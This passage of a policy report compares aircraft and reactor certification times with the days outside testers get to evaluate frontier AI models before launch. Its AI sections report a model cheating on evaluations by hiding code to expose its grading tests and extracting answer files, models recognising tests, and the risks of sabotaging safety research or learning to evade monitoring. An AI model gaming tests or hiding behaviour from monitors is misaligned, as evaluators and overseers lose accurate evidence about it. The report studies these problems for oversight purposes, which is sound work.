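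The MAX figures come from Elwell's September testimony. Four months earlier, in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (Elwell, 2019), he had said that Boeing filed the formal application in June 2012, which would make the review 57 months long. The January date probably refers to Boeing's first request. A memo from the U.S. Transportation Secretary also gives January.

The figure of 200,000 hours for the 787 comes from a U.S. Department of Transportation press release, *FAA Will Review Boeing 787 Design and Production* (11 January 2013). The release announced a review of the aircraft's critical systems four days after a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, so the department had an obvious reason to emphasise how much work the FAA had already done. That June, Margaret Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that certification had taken "hundreds of hours of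 FAA engineering review", while her written statement said that engineers had spent thousands of hours on it. The 200,000 figure may include every kind of technical specialist over the whole eight years, but neither the release nor the testimony gives a breakdown, so it is better treated as a rough total.

The same hearing included another figure of 200,000 hours, which is easy to confuse with the first. It counts the time Boeing's engineers spent finding out what had gone wrong with the battery and redesigning it.

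If the FAA's totals are about right, its staff put in roughly 2,000 hours a month on the 787 and 1,800 on the MAX. The FAA took longer on the 787, an entirely new design, than on the MAX, which Boeing sought to have approved as a change to the 737, first certified in 1967.

Sources also differ on the 787's flight-test hours, with Gilligan giving just over 900 and WBUR 4,645. Her figure probably covers only the flights that produced certification evidence, while WBUR's seems to include all of Boeing's test flying.

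### Which steps set the pace

For the 787, building the aircraft took much longer than testing it in flight. Boeing and the FAA could work on issue papers, the certification plan and many of the safety analyses while Boeing was still designing the aircraft. Extra FAA staff might have finished some of this work earlier, but flight tests would still have had to wait until Boeing had built an aircraft.

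Flight testing then took 20 months. Six aircraft flew 4,645 hours in that time, or less than 40 hours a month each, which a long-haul airliner in normal service can fly in three or four days. Not all six will have been available from the start, but even so, flying took up little of the time. Test aircraft spend long periods on the ground while engineers fit instruments, change the set-up for the next test, study the results and fix problems. More aircraft can shorten this part of the review up to a point, but they don't help with a test that depends on a fix to an earlier problem.

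The 787 battery redesign shows how quickly the FAA can complete a narrow review. On 16 January 2013, after a second battery incident forced a 787 in Japan to make an emergency landing, the FAA grounded the aircraft. Boeing submitted a plan for a fix on 17 February. The FAA approved the plan on 12 March, authorised test flights on 25 March and approved the finished design on 19 April, 61 days after Boeing's first submission. FAA specialists watched the tests and spent weeks on the analysis.

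Few reviews start with such advantages. The aircraft already existed, and only the battery system was changing. Boeing had a strong reason to put its engineers on the problem because its fleet was grounded and deliveries had stopped. In a few months, Boeing spent about as many hours on that one system as the FAA reports spending on the whole aircraft in more than eight years.

The FAA also approved the fix before anyone knew what had caused the short circuits. Boeing had narrowed the cause to four or five possibilities and changed the design to guard against all of them. It also added insulation between the battery's cells and an enclosure that vents gas outside the aircraft if a cell still fails. In one test on an operating aircraft, its engineers heated a cell until it failed, and the battery kept working for another hour.

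The FAA made these tests its new standard for lithium-ion batteries in aircraft. The original review was long enough to have included much of this work. The 2007 special conditions set nine requirements for the batteries, and the committee's staff said the certification tests reflected the best practice of the time. The reviewers lacked the testing methods that Boeing and the FAA developed after the failures, and more time would have helped only if someone had thought to use it to develop them.

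### The 777X

The 777X is a larger version of Boeing's 777, with new engines, a new composite wing and folding wingtips. Boeing originally planned to deliver the first one in 2020. By November 2026 the FAA had not certified the 777-9, the first model in the family.

In November 2025 the FAA let Boeing begin the third of five major phases of certification flights for the 777X, according to Reuters' *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials* (2025). This phase was the largest round of tests in the programme, and by then the delays had cost Boeing more than $15 billion in accounting charges. Military Aerospace's *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service* reported that the FAA had since approved phase 4B, and that Boeing expected the certificate by the end of 2026. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, hoped for early 2027, according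 to Boynton and Norris in *FAA Administrator Signals 777X Certification In 2027*.

In September Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced more delays to the 777X because its GE9X engines still lacked an approval, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* on the German site airliners.de. In November Lufthansa, the first customer, learned that its first 777-9 would not arrive in the first quarter of 2027 as planned. Lufthansa now expects it in the second quarter, but Boeing has not guaranteed that.

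According to *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the immediate cause of the 777-9's delay is an engine seal that Boeing still has to modify. The FAA must approve the change before Boeing can complete its tests under the ETOPS rules, which govern how far a twin-engined aircraft may fly from the nearest airport where it could land in an emergency. Because these steps must happen in order, they are part of the review's critical path. A larger FAA staff might approve the seal sooner, but Boeing would still have to design it and fly the tests.

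Other tests can go on at the same time. VietnamPlus' *Boeing thử nghiệm máy bay hai động cơ lớn nhất thế giới* reported that one 777-9 began tests on 3 November at a Bolivian airport 3,104 metres above sea level, where thin air reduces wing lift and engine thrust. Another had been in Iceland since late October for crosswind tests. To speed up the programme, Boeing had also brought back a third test aircraft after a long break, though it admitted that some tests might run into 2027.

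Boeing also blames closer scrutiny, saying that the FAA has asked for much more documentation and oversight since the MAX crashes (Up in the Sky, *Kan Boeing eindelijk verder met 777X?*, 2025). A Boeing vice-president told AIN (2022) that the agency was taking longer than before to approve the company's documents, and that both sides were being more rigorous and still learning to work under the new regime.

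The MAX 10 gives the claim some support, although a manufacturer with a late aircraft has an interest in blaming its regulator. Before the crashes, the MAX took about five years to certify. The MAX 10, a longer version, needed more than nine years from its public launch at the 2017 Paris air show to its certificate. The two periods start at different points, and KJZZ attributed the MAX 10's delays to technical problems as well as regulatory ones. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain without stricter review.

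It is impossible to tell from the public record how much of the 777X's delay comes from stricter review. Military Aerospace also lists engineering changes and supply problems, which interact with the FAA's demands. When Boeing changes a part, its engineers have to revise the analysis and perhaps repeat tests, and the FAA may want to see more of that work than it would have ten years ago. The engine seal is a clearer case, because Boeing has to change it and would have had to under the old system too, if someone had found the fault.

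## How many days testers have had with frontier models

Since autumn 2024, outside testers have usually had about a week with a frontier model before its launch, judging by the cases with published durations. METR's work on GPT-5 in 2025 took about three weeks, and UK AISI's work on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 took three working days. Testers who need another week with a model cannot delay its launch, whereas a faulty engine seal can delay the 777X's certification.

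### The published record

Most of the figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and report their safety tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an online list by miclchen, collects the testing windows that have been disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is a good guide but not an authority. Its entries for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and its dates for UK AISI's work on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 match Anthropic's earlier cards. METR wrote in its newsletter that it received a GPT-4.5 checkpoint a week before release.

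Where the table below cites only miclchen, the figure depends on that list's interpretation of a system card or a tester's report. The GPT-4 figure comes from a *Financial Times* article summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. METR (2026) described its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in detail but did not give the number of days.

| Model | Launch | Tester | Testing window | Source |
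|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outside experts | About six months for the whole programme | The Decoder |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | About two and a half months before launch, inferred from dates | miclchen |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | miclchen |
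| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR, miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access four weeks before launch | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week, with access seven days before launch | Anthropic, miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
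| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week each for biology and cyber tests | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated; first access 12 days before launch | Anthropic |
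| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | METR | Not stated in METR's report | METR |

The GPT-4 and GPT-4o figures cover whole testing programmes. Excluding those, nine of the 12 windows of known length in the table were eight days or shorter. The three longer ones were METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The windows have not shrunk steadily, since METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and about three weeks with GPT-5 a year later.

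The public record gets thinner after April 2026. The newest entry in miclchen's list is GPT-5.5, and the list does not include Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Most of those models came out later, so their absence does not show that testers had no time with them or that developers kept the testing time secret. METR published a report on Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes that report as a partnership with the developer.

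### Access days and working days

OpenAI reported 15 days for METR's work on o3, and METR reported three weeks. OpenAI may have counted only working days, which would make the two figures equal, but neither organization explained its count. If OpenAI meant calendar days, the figures differ by almost a week.

Weekends matter more in short windows. UK AISI started testing Opus 4.5 on a Thursday, so its eight days probably included six working days. That would be twice the time it had with Opus 4.6, though the table makes it look nearly three times as long. METR's six days with o1-preview and SecureBio's eight with GPT-5.5 also included a weekend. Computers can run tests over a weekend, so testers mainly lose time for reading results, fixing problems and deciding what to try next.

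Testers' access to a model can last longer than the time they have to test it. Anthropic gave UK AISI a version of Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, and the testers had to send their findings in time for Anthropic to include them in the system card. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August and published on launch day, 7 August. It therefore had 22 days before sharing preliminary results and 28 before launch. In the table, GPT-5 is the only model tested since 2025 for which a tester may have had 20 working days of access, the minimum considered appropriate for most such evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

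Testers may be working on several models at once. In its progress report for June to August 2025, METR (2025) listed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4 among the other models it had evaluated since its previous report. Its staff may therefore not all have worked full-time on GPT-5 during the three weeks they had with it.

The table also leaves out windows of undisclosed length. METR lists 12 evaluation reports produced with developers, and lengths are available for only six of them. METR did some of that work after launch. Google DeepMind appears in miclchen's list only once, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, when outside groups had access for "a number of weeks". It is hard to guess whether the missing windows were longer or shorter, because developers have more reason to publicise a long window, while testers have more reason to mention a short one, if only to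 explain the limits of their findings.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, while OpenAI was preparing to release o3, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, says eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess OpenAI's models. GPT-4 had been tested for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester from the report as saying of the more powerful new models, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

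The paper's sources also complained about what OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become if someone gave them extra training on subjects such as biological weapons. This requires building special datasets and often hiring outside experts. The paper reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the versions it released.

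OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that no common standard required extra training, and said that it followed best practices and was open about its methods. This does not answer the complaint that newer models had not gone through the same tests. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a result from these tests only for GPT-4o, an older model.

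Comparing six months for GPT-4 with a few days for newer models overstates the difference, because the two figures measure different things. The six months cover the whole effort on GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for it in August 2022, but the system card does not state how long any of them had access. The figures in days for newer models cover the time particular people or groups had. METR had at least 15 days with o3. Others may well have had much less, and the *Financial Times* was reporting on OpenAI's own staff as well as outsiders. Nobody has published figures that compare the same kind of tester on GPT-4 and o3.

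OpenAI gave outside testers much more access to its next major model, GPT-5, that summer. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the added access and better testing methods allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

### Inside a testing window

Testers first need working access to the right version of the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risks. By contrast, Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 within its eight days. When a new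 checkpoint arrives partway through a short review, testers may have to repeat some of their work.

The tester then connects the model to a harness, the software that gives the model tasks, lets it use tools such as a command line, and records what it does. OpenAI sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Harness problems can delay developers as well as outside testers. When Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.6, it skipped three of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking tests, because of infrastructure problems and lack of time.

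Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. This could give a model an opportunity to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic found no sign of this and did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, but it warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

The next step is elicitation, which can change the result a great deal. On one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental harness as with the standard one. A tester who uses the first harness that works may therefore report less than half the score the model can reach, and cannot tell from the score that a better set-up exists.

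The main test runs mostly need computing power. METR's suite consists of software tasks of varying difficulty, many of which can run in parallel. CAISI had Opus 4.6 attempt hundreds of hacking challenges during its one-week cyber window. It also had security specialists use the model on real tasks, which is harder to speed up, and some test sessions lasted several days. Within the week, CAISI found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

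Reading the transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run, can take much longer than a tester expects. METR uses its task suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated during this testing. In one case the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests that would score it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

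METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, gave 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust. It still concluded, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had provided, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That conclusion is reasonable, but the outside evaluation depended on the developer's own evidence for one of its main findings.

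Automated testing speeds up test runs much more than it speeds up the close reading of transcripts. OpenAI cited automation in 2025 as a reason shorter testing windows were acceptable. Without reading transcripts closely, METR might have reported a time horizon about 24 times as long as its standard method gave.

Testers usually send preliminary findings before the launch. METR sent its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before release, and those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten days after getting its first checkpoint. Apollo and UK AISI sent initial summaries for Sonnet 4.5 on what Anthropic called "fairly short notice".

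The developer then replies and may decide what the tester can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers provide access to their models and the computing to run them.

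Some results reach the public only after launch. UK AISI's summary for Opus 4.5 appeared in the system card, and UK AISI published its own post two days after the release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) describes the methods in more detail. On 12 March 2026, five weeks after Opus 4.6 launched, METR published its review of Anthropic's report on whether the model might sabotage its users' work, so a customer deciding in February whether to use the model could not have read the review.

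### Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6

Apollo's early tests of Opus 4.6 found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often said it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in normal use, so a good result could mean very little. Apollo believed it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's behaviour, and that these would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 5 February.

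Apollo did not say how much time it needed or whether it had asked for more. A few extra days would probably not have been enough, because its existing tests no longer worked well on this model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's statement, which made Anthropic's safety case look weaker.

UK AISI did reach conclusions about Opus 4.6 in three working days. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3 percent of UK AISI's interactions, down from 11 percent for Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for Opus 4.5. So Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at telling tests from real use, even though it mentioned tests less often in UK AISI's scenarios. Apollo recorded more such remarks, possibly because it used different scenarios.

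UK AISI also had the narrower question of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research at a company like Anthropic. It already had comparable results from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and three days were enough to repeat and extend that work. UK AISI found no sabotage, but it warned that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or wait until it was confident of not getting caught. It had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not tested for any other danger.

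### Other work that testers left undone

METR had much more time with o3 than UK AISI had with Opus 4.6, but it was also dissatisfied. It called the period relatively short and said it had tried only simple harnesses, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, so its results were closer to a minimum for o3's abilities than an estimate of them. It also said testing a model's abilities before launch was not enough on its own to manage the risks.

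When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it published Apollo's finding that the model strategically deceived people in fewer circumstances than comparable models. Apollo also said the model was sometimes more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low rate of deception. The same difficulty had come up four months before Opus 4.6, and Apollo chose then to publish its findings with a warning.

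In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi argued that outside testers had only days with the model and that this was not enough. He thought he would probably have supported the release if testers had examined the model properly. He objected to launching without knowing whether it was safe, which fits Apollo's statement better than a claim that the model was dangerous would.

A longer testing window would not resolve METR's worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about cases of the model misbehaving inside the company, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught them. A later model that misbehaved less often might be safer, or might have learned during training to avoid the monitoring. METR said that testing before launch could not determine which, because that would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

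## Testing periods written into rules and agreements

Under the US executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with outside partners. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The two periods are about the same length, since 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, but the American figure is a maximum and the European one is the usual minimum. Both schemes are voluntary, so neither guarantees outside testers more than the week or so they have usually had.

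### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute. They give the government access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service. That wording doesn't specify how long the access must last, but CAISI's published testing windows have been about a week each.

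The agreements also let CAISI keep testing after launch, when it no longer has to meet a release date. The developer can still fix problems found then, but customers may already have run into them.

The Congressional Research Service also noted that the agreements did not provide for public information about the tests and left out some frontier developers. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

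### What the 30 days cover

The June order, as published in the Federal Register, allows access for "up to 30 days", so a developer that offers a week is still taking part. The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", organizations that get it early partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. That release may come well before the public launch. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the order more loosely, as a request for previews before models reach the public.

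The end point of the 30 days matters when a model is released in stages. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations in April 2026. It announced an expansion to about 200 on 2 June, the day President Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. If the order had existed in April, the government's 30 days would have ended before the first 50 organizations got the model, and officials would have had no further period before the expansion or a general launch.

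The order applies only to a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would therefore not be covered. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* linked the order to models such as Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers.

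A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The order sets no time limit for the answer, and it is unclear whether this step counts towards the 30 days. If it does, the agencies could use part of the 30 days to decide whether the model qualifies.

The order also does not specify whether testers get a version of the model with weaker safeguards or can read its raw reasoning. METR had both for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order protects developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but the Congressional Research Service expects that companies taking part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and safety tests. It also warns that holding such details in federal systems could attract attackers.

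The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role, despite CAISI's experience testing models. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service thought it unclear what resources the agencies would have for the technical work.

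The order does not specify what happens after a bad finding. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a developer could not sue under it to get an answer by day 30. The agencies can help choose the trusted partners, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them, according to Mondaq. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. His worry is plausible, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

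### How 90 days became 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR called the final version a workable starting point. Tom's Hardware reported that a still earlier draft would have made the review mandatory.

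Companies argued that a longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Their argument is strongest if the government's period starts only when the model is finished. If officials get access while the developer is still running its own tests, a 30-day review might add a few days or none. But the officials may then be testing a checkpoint that differs from the released model.

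Mondaq describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The published accounts of this dispute discuss how much delay was acceptable, but none mentions an estimate of how long the tests take.

### The unpublished framework

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finished the voluntary framework for these arrangements by the 1 August deadline, and that an official said talks on the next steps were under way. But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

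In September more than 25 groups from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework's text. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). The White House had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The groups argued that this secrecy entrenched the biggest companies.

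There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail them. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the White House could publish how long the review lasts, when it starts and what kind of access it requires without revealing any test. Open-source developers in particular need to know how the order treats a model with no trusted-partner stage. Posting a model's files online makes it available to everyone at once, so the order's end point does not fit that kind of release.

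Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell whether the framework kept the 30 days. The agencies may have chosen a shorter period, or different periods for different tests.

### Since October

On 4 October Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. According to CNA's list, the dates that companies agreed with the White House on 3 December cover auditors, board committees and internal controls, but no testing period.

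The Associated Press reported in November that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this could lead the center to change or tone down its findings to suit the industry. Others think it could bring the center more prominence and money. A fixed testing period would not address the critics' worry, because the office could still influence what the testers reported.

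Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, is the clearest proposal for a fixed testing period. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. Unlike the June order, the bill would cover help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

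The NSA would review a model before its first release and again before any substantially modified version is deployed. Developers adjust models often, so a broad definition of "substantial" could keep the NSA reviewing the same product for much of the year, while a narrow one would let important changes through without review.

If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without a completed review. An unfinished review would favour the developer, unlike at the NRC. The rule would protect developers from an agency that never answered, but it would also give them less reason to answer the NSA's questions quickly as the deadline approached.

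### The EU's 20 business days

The European figure comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and most methods of evaluating them. Systemic risks are the large-scale dangers that the EU associates with the most capable models. Evaluations may be shorter in the remaining cases.

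Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most advanced models. The chapter sets out one way to meet those duties, the experts who led its drafting explained in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A developer that doesn't sign must meet them another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code could also shape global expectations as a minimum standard.

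According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code must also appoint independent external evaluators, with two exemptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, judged by benchmark results and features such as architecture. Usually only the company that made both models has enough information to show this. The second is for a developer that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

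The second exemption could be important because few groups do this work, and a developer might find every qualified one busy. The developer's own staff would then get the 20 days, and outsiders could have no time with the model.

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory sends a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models. The law firm BCLP describes a duty to submit this report but no duty to wait for a reply. The report gives the developer's account of any bad finding and how the developer responded. After launch, according to BCLP, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

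### The periods side by side

| Rule or agreement | Period | When it runs | Who has to follow it | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 | No number in the public description | Before and after public release | The two companies, by agreement | CAISI reports it but cannot block release |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Before release to trusted partners | Nobody; developers may take part | No set consequence |
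| EU code of practice, July 2025 | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Before the model goes on the EU market | Developers that sign | The developer reports the risk and its safeguards to the AI Office |
| American AI Security Act, a bill | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Before first release and after substantial modifications | Developers of covered models | Deployment generally depends on following NSA recommendations |

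The bill is the only entry that would both set a testing period and bind developers without their agreement, and the only one not in effect.

### What the numbers rest on

The June order gives no reason for the 30-day period, and its history suggests the number was a political bargain. That does not make it a bad number, because a full 30 days would give the government about four times as long as CAISI had for its cyber tests of Opus 4.6. The extra weeks would be most useful for slow work, such as having specialists use the model on real tasks.

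The EU figure may have a better basis, since its drafters were independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. But a single number for most risks and methods is necessarily crude, because an automated set of hacking challenges and an experiment on whether a model helps people with laboratory work need very different amounts of time.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is the closest thing to a trial of the European number. METR had 20 working days between first access and launch. Its chief executive rated the evaluation above earlier ones, partly because of better methods, but METR had to share its preliminary results after about 16 of those days.

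There is some evidence that three or four weeks of testing is better than one, but very little that it is enough. Apollo's trouble with Opus 4.6 is evidence against any fixed testing period, because Apollo needed new experiments as well as more days. Under a rule that gave it 20 business days, Apollo might have produced a useful report, or it might have declined to give an assessment three weeks later than it did.

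Testers could improve on these guesses by recording when in each evaluation they made each important finding. If serious problems often turned up in the last few days, that would be a good reason to allow more time. CAISI has run enough evaluations to begin doing this, but it has stopped publishing its reports, and in August Congress began asking why.

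## Calendar time and reviewer hours

The EU's 20 business days and the US order's 30 days specify calendar time but not how much work reviewers do, and longer reviews don't always involve more work. The NRC took 76 months to renew the operating licence of the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts and 39 months to renew Callaway's in Missouri, according to its *Responses to Requests for Information* (2015), written for two senators. It billed Pilgrim's owner $3.5 million and Callaway's $6.9 million. Most of an NRC bill is for staff time, and the hourly rate rose only a little between the two reviews, so Callaway's review probably took nearly twice as much work as Pilgrim's in about half the time.

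In their 2016 report on design certification, NRC staff noted beneath the table of durations that the figures "may not reflect the actual staff level of effort".

### A rough formula

Duration and reviewer hours are related roughly like this:

D ≈ max(C, H ÷ (N × h)) + W

The values in the table are for the hypothetical team of four testers who had three days with a model. They exclude the ten hours of planning beforehand.

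| Symbol | Meaning | Test team |
|---|---|---|
| D | Duration, in working days | 3 |
| C | Critical path of the reviewers' own steps, in working days | 2.5 |
| H | Reviewer hours that the work needs | 96 |
| N | Number of reviewers | 4 |
| h | Hours per working day that each reviewer spends on this review | 8 |
| W | Working days when the whole review waits for the applicant | 0 |

Four people need three days to do 96 hours of work. The critical path is two and a half days, so staffing sets the duration. A fifth tester would shorten the work to two and a half days, and a sixth would make no difference. Adding testers stops helping once their number, N, reaches H ÷ (C × h), where H is the total hours of work, C is the critical path in days, and h is the hours each person works per day. Here that is 96 ÷ (2.5 × 8), or 4.8 people.

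The formula is crude. H changes during a review, because new reviewers need briefing and an unfinished application creates extra work. C grows if reviewers find a problem that has to be fixed before they can continue. Reviewers also can't swap jobs freely, so a review may be short of earthquake specialists while its software specialists have little to do. W should include only the waits that hold up the whole review, since staff can usually work on another chapter while a company prepares an answer.

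Eight hours a day is also too high for h over a long review. The NRC told the senators that its technical staff spent an average of 1,420 hours a year directly on the agency's safety work, excluding leave, holidays and administration. That is about five and a half hours a day over every weekday of the year.

### Estimating hours from fees

The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so its fees give a rough value for H. According to *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*, a post on the nuclear industry blog Atomic Insights, NuScale paid more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of NRC staff time before it applied, or about $256 an hour. NEI put the fees for the same period at $12 million, which would make it $279. Both figures are close to the rates the NRC used to price paperwork, which were $257 in a 2010 filing and $274 in a 2013 filing.

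Dividing the fees for three large reactors by those two rates gives the estimates below.

| Design | Fees, $ million | Estimated hours at $274 | Estimated hours at $257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 with amendment | 45.3 | 165,000 | 176,000 |
| ESBWR | 68.2 | 249,000 | 265,000 |
| US EPR (suspended) | 82.6 | 301,000 | 321,000 |

These estimates count contractors' costs as NRC staff hours, which makes them too high. For the APR1400 review in the 2015 financial year, the NRC expected to bill about $8.7 million, of which $2 million was apparently for contractors. If the ESBWR's bills had the same mix, nearly a quarter of its estimated hours were not staff hours. However, the hourly rate was probably lower in the early 2000s, when the AP1000 and ESBWR work began, and a lower rate would mean more hours for the same money.

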